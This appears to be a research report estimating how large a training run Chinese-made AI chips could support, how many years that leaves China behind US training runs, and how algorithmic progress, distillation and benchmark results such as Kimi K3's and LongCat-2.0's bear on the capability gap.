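The low case counts only chips with Chinese HBM, at 300,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 and 550,000 in 2028. The high case uses McGuire's "very aggressive" assumption of four million chips in 2027, equivalent to about 2 million H100s, and assumes the same output in 2028. This raises the ceiling by only about half, because each year's production adds to an existing stock and one developer gets a small part of it.

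Concentrating more chips at one site could change the result more. VNET's Ulanqab campus could reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in late 2027. If all its chips were Ascends and were used for one run, the same assumptions would give 5 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the central estimate of the ceiling for that date.

The all-Chinese ceiling should grow faster, since it starts from almost nothing. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs would reach about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days of 16-bit training, if DeepSeek changed its plans for them and Huawei delivered them with Chinese memory. The stock of chips with Chinese HBM would then nearly triple during 2028. If the largest cluster grew in proportion, the all-Chinese ceiling would come close to the central estimate of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Chinese-designed chips by the end of that year. By then, most new Ascends will have to use Chinese memory anyway.

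All these projections depend on faster recovery from failures. A cluster equivalent to 198,000 H100s would need to restart in under four minutes to keep goodput at 60%, even if each of its chips were as fast as an H100.

Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, could reduce the training time lost to failures because a cluster would need fewer chips. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports a launch in the first quarter of 2027, in which case data centres could have the first 960DTs running by the middle of the year. Even if the total speed of the chips Huawei produces stays the same, a cluster equivalent to 121,000 H100s would contain about 120,000 960DTs, compared with roughly 280,000 950DTs. If each 960DT failed as often as a 950DT and restarts took 15 minutes, the goodput share would be about 50% instead of 29%, so the cluster would do 1.7 times as much training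 at the same combined peak speed.

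## How many years behind US training runs this leaves China

The largest documented training run on Chinese chips used about 10^25 FLOP, and the central estimate of what those chips could support in early 2027 is 10^26 FLOP. Converting either figure into years of lag requires knowing how large American training runs have been and how fast they have grown.

### The largest known US runs

Leading models have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP since at least March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that the first model in its data to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The training run for its successor, Grok 4, is still the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26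 FLOP.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores and hardware |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, duration and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with Anthropic's other models |
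| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | – |

All the figures come from Epoch AI, which rates its Grok 3 estimate as high-precision and its Claude Opus 4 estimate as speculative. Some people have suggested that xAI completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls the claim dubious.

### How outsiders estimate an undisclosed run

When a developer publishes its parameters and tokens, or its chips and training time, outsiders can estimate training compute with the same two formulas used for Chinese runs. Sometimes they know only the cost, which they divide by the price of renting chips. Most American laboratories now publish none of these figures, so Epoch AI has also estimated compute from benchmark scores.

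For each benchmark, the method fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model whose compute is undisclosed. It then takes the median across benchmarks. Because training methods improve, including older, less efficient models would overestimate a newer model's compute, so the method fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

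Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known compute of one model at a time. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, one of the worst, was 4.6 times too high.

An error of that size barely affects the date of the first 10^26 run. If GPT-4.5 took 2.2 times its estimated compute, it also passed 10^26, but OpenAI released it in the same month as Grok 3. Models released since then are a larger problem, because Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer, and has little data on closed models after early 2025.

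### What Anthropic disclosed

The best new evidence comes from Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that these totals include reinforcement learning.

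The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. His working figure for Fable 5.0 is now about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. For the larger model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027, he has lowered his guess from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to 1.5 × 10^27, partly because he now assumes 16-bit training instead of 8-bit.

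Before this disclosure, outside guesses for the largest runs behind 2026 models had reached 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size is still possible at OpenAI, Google or SpaceX, but the size of their data centres is no longer enough evidence for one. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That projection also looks too high if other laboratories resemble Anthropic.

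The same week, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, showed a curve of how well the company's models predict text after pre-training. That curve can't settle the question, because better data and methods improve prediction, as does more compute.

### Measuring the lag by date

One way to measure the lag is to find when an American laboratory first completed a run at least as large as the Chinese one. The date lag is the time between the two runs.

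| Chinese run | FLOP | First known US run at least as large | Date lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, when published in April 2025 | 1.07 × 10^25 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 |
| The same record, as of December 2026 | 1.07 × 10^25 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.7 |
| Chinese-designed ceiling, run ending April 2027 | 1.0 × 10^26 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 2.2 |
| All-Chinese ceiling, run ending July 2027 | 3 × 10^25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 3.6 |

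The lag for completed runs rose from 2.1 to 3.7 years only because the Chinese record did not change. The lag for each of the two ceilings would be a few months longer if the developer needed time for post-training, since the American dates are release dates.

The date lag moves in jumps. Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, was the first known American run larger than GPT-4.5's 6.4 × 10^25, so every Chinese run between those sizes is dated against Grok 3. Claude Opus 4 is also between them, but it came out three months later. All three central ceilings projected from early 2027 to the end of 2028 are in this range. Because the comparison would stay with Grok 3, China would fall a year further behind each year on this measure, even though its largest feasible run would be growing by about 60% a year.

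### Measuring the lag by growth

The other measure asks how long American runs take to grow by a factor equal to the gap:

growth lag = ln(US compute ÷ Chinese compute) ÷ ln(annual US growth factor)

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Compute rose 22-fold in the 23 months between GPT-4 and Grok 3, which closely fits this trend.

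At that rate, a 50-fold gap is ln(50) ÷ ln(5), or 2.4 years. The table repeats the calculation for slower growth.

| Comparison | Gap | 5-fold growth (years) | 4-fold (years) | 3-fold (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed Chinese run and Grok 4 | 50-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Completed Chinese run and a possible 1.3 × 10^27 run | 130-fold | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Chinese-designed ceiling and Grok 4 | 5-fold | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
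| Chinese-designed ceiling and Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next run | 15-fold | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The last row compares two runs that would start at about the same time, so it is the most useful for early 2027, although both figures are estimates.

The largest US training runs may recently have grown closer to threefold a year than fivefold. If the fivefold trend had continued after Grok 3, the largest run would now be around 9 × 10^27 FLOP, but there is no public sign of a run that size. Growth from GPT-4 to a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in December 2026 would average threefold a year. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, the average is only 2.3-fold.

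Growth could also stay slow. Epoch AI estimates that longer training times have provided about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. That contribution should end in about 2027, when runs reach their maximum useful length. Without it, fivefold growth would fall to roughly threefold (5^(2/3) ≈ 2.9), unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

A given gap represents more years when US training runs grow more slowly. If the US took a long time to build a 50-fold lead, China would also take a long time to repeat that growth. Slower US growth still helps China by keeping the gap from widening.

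For completed runs, the growth lag of 2.4 years is roughly the time American laboratories took to get from a run the size of China's present record to Grok 4. The date lag is longer, at 3.7 years, because it also includes the 17 months since Grok 4's release, during which no larger run became known.

A reasonable central estimate is that the largest run feasible on Chinese-designed accelerators trails US runs by about two years. The one-year result assumes that no US training run will have exceeded Grok 4's by the spring of 2027, which is unlikely given how much hardware has been added since 2025. Completed runs trail by about two and a half to four years.

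### Comparing one ceiling with another

Comparing the largest feasible Chinese run with actual American runs understates China's lag, because American laboratories could also train larger models than they do. At the MFU, goodput share and 100-day duration used for the Chinese estimate, Colossus 2's 1,475,000 H100-equivalents could perform 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in one run, 19 times as much as the largest feasible Chinese run.

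Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since xAI opened Colossus 1 in August 2024. At that rate, a 19-fold gap is 4.3 doublings, or about two and a half years. This comparison also has a weakness, because SpaceX rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic and would have to clear the site of other work, as a Chinese owner would at Ulanqab.

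### Why chips, countries and runs give different answers

Reports of how far China is behind often differ because they measure different things. The next table applies the growth formula to several of them.

| What is compared | Gap | Annual growth used | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip: Nvidia B300 and Ascend 910C | 3.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.6 |
| Annual output: Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | 25-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.5 |
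| All AI chips in the United States and in China | 7-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.7 |
| All AI chips in the United States and all Ascends, end of 2025 | 20-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.5 |
| Largest site: Colossus 2 and Horinger | 18-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.4 |
| Largest completed run | 50-fold | 5-fold | 2.4 |

The gap in chip speed is the smallest, but it amounts to more years than the 18-fold gap between sites because single chips improve slowly. Cottier and Bye rate the B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100s, and the B200 arrived roughly two years after the H100, which works out to 1.6-fold growth a year. Data centres grow much faster because their owners also buy more chips. Epoch AI's estimate of a three- to four-year lag in chip speed is higher than the figure here partly because it covers newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic.

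Huawei makes slower chips than Nvidia and fewer of them, so its output has about 1/25 of the total computing power of Nvidia's, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The growth rate in that row comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You), which covers sales of all AI chips since 2024. Sales grew faster in 2023, so 3.5 years is probably a little too long.

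The lag is shortest when measured by national computing stocks, because those include foreign chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The growth rate used for national stocks, 3.3-fold a year, is the world average since 2022 from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If China's stock includes only the Ascend chips made before 2026, the gap with the United States at the end of 2025 was about 20-fold.

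A country's total computing power and the size of its largest training run can change independently. China could halve its gap with the US in total computing power without increasing its largest run, if the new chips went to many owners. It could also make its largest run ten times bigger with chips it already has.

### Is the lag growing?

The usable stock of Ascend chips should grow by about 60% a year through 2028, and the central estimate of the largest feasible training run grows with it. American computing power is growing faster. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026.

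If both growth rates hold, the change in the growth lag each year is:

1 − ln(Chinese growth factor) ÷ ln(US growth factor)

If Chinese runs grow 1.6-fold a year and American runs grow threefold, the lag lengthens by about seven months a year. If American runs grow fivefold, it lengthens by eight or nine months a year. The lag would stop growing only if American growth also slowed to 1.6-fold a year.

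The next year could be an exception. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until late 2027. By then, VNET's campus in Ulanqab could triple to 388,000 H100-equivalents. If the campus really runs on Ascends, that would cut the gap between the largest sites from about 12-fold to less than fourfold.

That narrowing might not last long. In December 2025, the world's largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized runs a month. Lee (2025) projects in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. An 11-fold rise in two years is again about 3.3-fold a year, so the pause in 2027 looks more like the result of uneven construction than a slowdown.

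Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia's advantage in computing speed per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an advantage in total computing power produced of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

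Those products are much larger than the 25-fold gap in total output, apparently because they leave out the stockpiled foreign memory and the 950PR. So the gap should halve for Ascends that depend on Chinese HBM, but it will probably widen for Ascends as a whole. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 100 million H100s in 2028, about 70 times the 1.4 million in the central supply case for Huawei.

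Whether the gap widens or narrows therefore depends on what counts as "Chinese-made". The largest run feasible on all-Chinese chips could grow from 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the first half of 2027 to about 2.5 × 10^26 by the end of 2028, which is more than threefold a year. That would keep up with American runs if they grow threefold a year, but not if they grow fivefold. Most of this growth comes from replacing foreign parts, and it will slow once nearly all new Ascend chips contain Chinese memory.

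### Why the lag may be shorter than it looks

American labs have far more chips than Chinese labs but use only a small share of them for any single run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably about half the total for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, and he said that committing them to one run "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI instead released GPT-5, which Epoch AI thinks took less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5.

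Anthropic made a similar choice. It had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. At the efficiency assumed for the Chinese ceiling, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 78,000 of them, or less than 7%, for 100 days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that.

A Chinese developer that gave one run priority over everything else could therefore match the training compute of most Claude models released in 2026 using Chinese-designed chips, so the largest feasible run has no lag in compute behind those models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues more generally that export controls affect a whole AI industry more easily than individual training runs.

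### Why it may be longer

Anthropic's small runs are less encouraging for China than they may seem, because they depend on efficient training methods, which developers find by running many experiments. Developers need to do this before they commit to a long run, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, has said that a developer first wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing". These experiments take computing power, and at the end of 2025 Anthropic alone had nearly as much of it as all the Ascends likely to be usable in early 2027, which many Chinese companies have to share.

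A developer with only 100,000 Ascends could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP but might have to guess at the best design for it. Published research, open models and experiments on Nvidia chips would help, but a run that depended on those experiments would be weaker evidence of what Chinese hardware can support alone.

Chips also reach Chinese developers late. Cottier and Bye assume they arrive about four months after they are sold. According to Epoch AI, the American cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. The difference of a few months is much smaller than the other lags, but it affects every new generation of chip.

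Demand may also absorb much of the extra supply. McGuire argues in his analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that China's shortage will worsen because its need for AI computing is growing exponentially. If so, a developer will find it harder to set aside a cluster for three months in 2028 than in 2027, even with more Ascends in the country.

The American side of every comparison here includes only public models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's newly published figures include unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. Their training compute is unknown. If one of them, or an unreleased model at another laboratory, took well over 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the gap is already wider than the one measured from Grok 4.

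## How far less compute holds a model back

Training runs on Chinese-made chips trail American runs by about two years in compute, but the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by less than a year in ability. One reason is that Chinese developers still seem to train their best models on Nvidia chips. The other is that training methods improve, so a later model needs less compute to reach the same ability.

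### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of compute that an older method would need to match a newer method's result. If methods improve by a factor of a each year, a run whose methods are t years newer than the older ones has:

effective compute = actual compute × a^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate of algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, training compute and release dates. Among the models with the best algorithms at each date, progress was about 9-fold a year, with estimates ranging from 3-fold to 40-fold. An earlier estimate, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), was 2.83-fold.

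Suppose a developer finishes a run of 10^26 FLOP on Ascends in April 2027, 1.75 years after xAI released Grok 4. At 9-fold progress a year, its effective compute in July 2025 terms would be:

10^26 × 9^1.75 = 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about nine times Grok 4's training compute. At 2.83-fold, it would be 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, still slightly more than Grok 4's.

American laboratories will also have better methods by then. If both sides' methods are equally good, a 15-fold gap in compute is still a 15-fold gap in effective compute, but it represents less time:

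ability lag ≈ ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(annual compute growth × annual algorithmic progress)

The compute used in American training runs grows threefold a year, so a 15-fold gap is a compute lag of 2.5 years. Algorithms also improve, which shortens the lag in ability to 10 months if they improve 9-fold a year, or 15 months if they improve 2.83-fold a year.

These figures may be too favourable to a developer with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured progress may result from larger runs, because some methods save more compute at larger scales. A developer whose runs stay near 10^25 FLOP might therefore gain less each year than the published rates indicate.

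Individual models can also differ far more than the formula predicts. Epoch AI gives Grok 4 a score of 147 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 four months later with less than a hundredth of the compute. Even if the compute needed for a given score fell 40-fold a year, that would explain only a 3.4-fold saving over four months. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with an estimated eighth of Grok 4's compute, so Chinese efficiency is probably not the main explanation. More likely, xAI got unusually little from its compute, or Epoch AI's estimate of that compute, which it labels speculative, is too high.

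### Ways to compensate for fewer chips

One way to get more from limited compute is to train a sparser mixture-of-experts model. Kimi K3, for example, sends each token through 16 of its 896 experts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims that this sparsity, a new attention design and better training recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier. American developers can use sparsity just as easily. The ratio of total to active parameters is 27 in K3 and 21 in the American model Beam.

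A developer can also get more from its data. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes using synthetic text to get more from a limited supply of good material. Moonshot also replaced the common AdamW optimiser with Muon, which produced better models in its tests with the same compute and data. Because Moonshot published these methods, American laboratories can copy them. Those laboratories publish much less about their own methods, and they have more chips for generating synthetic text.

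More post-training can improve a model without another pre-training run. DeepSeek kept the size and design of V4-Flash unchanged in its July 2026 update. Cunningham reports DeepSeek's claim that extra post-training alone lifted the model well above the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several agent and coding benchmarks. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot ran reinforcement learning for K3 in 51 million sandboxes, small virtual machines in which the model practises tasks. Post-training suits Ascend chips fairly well because most of the work is inference, but American laboratories benefit more because they can do more of it.

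The fourth method, distillation, trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, the total would be about 160 billion, less than 0.5% of a 35-trillion-token training set. Such data would therefore matter mainly in post-training, where a small amount of good data can improve a model substantially.

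American laboratories cannot benefit as much from distillation, because the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. They can still use it to make smaller versions of their own models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) suggests that Anthropic made Fable 5 this way from its larger Mythos Preview.

Distillation is therefore the only one of the four that favours the follower, and it depends on access that American companies can restrict. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The model is late partly because safeguards against distillation have improved, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

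### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the best example of a strong model with modest pre-training compute. Cunningham estimates that it took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming 35 trillion training tokens. With twice as many tokens, it would have taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, still only half the central estimate of what Ascends could support in early 2027.

When Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above it on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, according to scaling01. The Decoder reports that K3 also ranked first in front-end coding, based on people's preferences. But it scored about 39% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90%.

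K3 was also weaker at cyberattacks. In a joint evaluation by the British and American government testing institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

These uneven results could come from distillation, training aimed at popular benchmarks, or Moonshot's choice of what to work on. The head of Arena, the company behind the coding ranking, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. A model trained only to imitate others would not easily outperform them, but the ranking is a narrow test because it relies on people's votes on how a web page looks.

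Moonshot probably trained K3 on Nvidia chips, which Cunningham thinks it reserves for such runs, so K3 is not evidence of what Chinese chips can do. The code for K3's new attention design uses CUTLASS, Nvidia's library for writing fast kernels. Moonshot also relies on computing power abroad, and The Business Times reports that losing all of it could double the time between the company's major releases, which is usually six months.

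### LongCat-2.0

Meituan did train LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips, so its scores are better evidence of how models trained on domestic hardware perform. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, compares it with American models available at about the time of its release. Meituan measured all of LongCat-2.0's scores itself. An asterisk marks an American model's score taken from its developer's own report.

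| Benchmark | LongCat-2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | 70.7* | 73.8* | 78.9* |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 59.5 | 54.2* | 58.6* | 69.2* |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 79.9 | 85.9* | 84.4* | 84.3* |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 81.8 | 90.0 | 79.5 | 75.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.9 | 94.3* | 93.6* | 92.4 |

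On these figures, LongCat-2.0 is close to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in coding but clearly behind Claude Opus 4.8. The asterisked comparisons are less reliable because the developers may have used different tools and settings.

Independent benchmark results are much weaker. Cunningham reports that they place LongCat-2.0 near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nemotron scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, which treats 50 as an unofficial threshold for frontier models. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, so Meituan's emphasis on coding and agents probably does not explain the whole difference.

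Compute doesn't explain very well why LongCat-2.0 trails K3 either. K3 used an estimated 2.4 times as much, a gap that algorithmic progress would close in about a year at the slower published rate and in less than five months at the faster one. Moonshot's experience, data and post-training probably matter more. LongCat-2.0's weaker results are therefore poor evidence that training on Ascend chips produces worse models, but no developer has yet used Chinese chips to pre-train a model that independent tests place at the frontier.

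### The gap in months

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, and by seven on average. CAISI, the American testing institute, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

K3 narrowed the gap. Using preliminary results, scaling01 calculated that it scored 155.5 on Epoch AI's index, between the scores of two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models gave a gap of 6.1 months. In November 2026, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, but gave no calculation. A range of five to nine months seems reasonable for late 2026.

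K3's lag is shorter than the compute formula suggests. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov guesses, it used over 12 times as much compute as K3, which would correspond to a lag of 9 to 14 months under the formula. Distillation could explain part of the difference between that figure and the actual lag. Followers also have an easier task because they can see from the leaders' models which skills are achievable.

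All these figures measure how long ago American models had the abilities Chinese models have now. Another measure is how long Chinese developers will take to reach today's American level. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, if Chinese progress continues at its recent pace. The new restrictions on chips and distillation could slow that progress.

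### A cost or a barrier?

Cunningham argues that export controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design models more than whether they can build them. A K3-sized run is well within the estimated limits of Ascend clusters. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that sanctions made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It predicts an American lead of only three to six months from a fivefold advantage in compute.

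Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a lead of a few months understates the American advantage. He puts the US lead in total AI compute at about nine to one, which lets American companies run more experiments in parallel. As AI systems do more of the research, extra chips add research labor. They can also run more AI workers in the rest of the economy.

K3 also illustrates these limits. If the final run was a fifth of the compute Moonshot spent on the model, the whole project took about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. On the central assumptions, 100,000 Ascend 910Cs could not supply that much in 100 days, and reinforcement learning for the next model would also need those chips. After the launch, Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price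 K3 as a discount alternative.

The two positions are partly compatible. The evidence favours Cunningham's view that the compute ceiling is mainly a cost when the goal is a single good model, but the shortage already looks like a real limit for a company that must test ideas, release new models regularly and serve millions of users.

Since 19 November 2026, US rules have required a licence for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing on advanced US chips in overseas data centres. If Moonshot loses that access but still releases a comparable advance by early 2027, the case for a hard limit will weaken. A wait of a year or more would strengthen that case, especially if the ability gap also grew.

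The result could be hard to interpret because American companies are restricting distillation of their models at the same time. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate abilities that come from domestic chips, talent and data from those that depend on American models or smuggled hardware. A delay at Z.ai or Moonshot could come from losing access to either the models or the hardware.

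A model developed entirely on Ascends would be stronger evidence. Its developer would need to disclose the compute used for experiments, the final run and post-training, and independent testers would need to include private or newly written problems, which are harder to target in training. If the model came within about six months of the American frontier, the compute ceiling would seem to burden developers without keeping them far behind. Parrack's concern about total compute would still apply if the developer needed a year to produce a successor or could serve only a small number of users.
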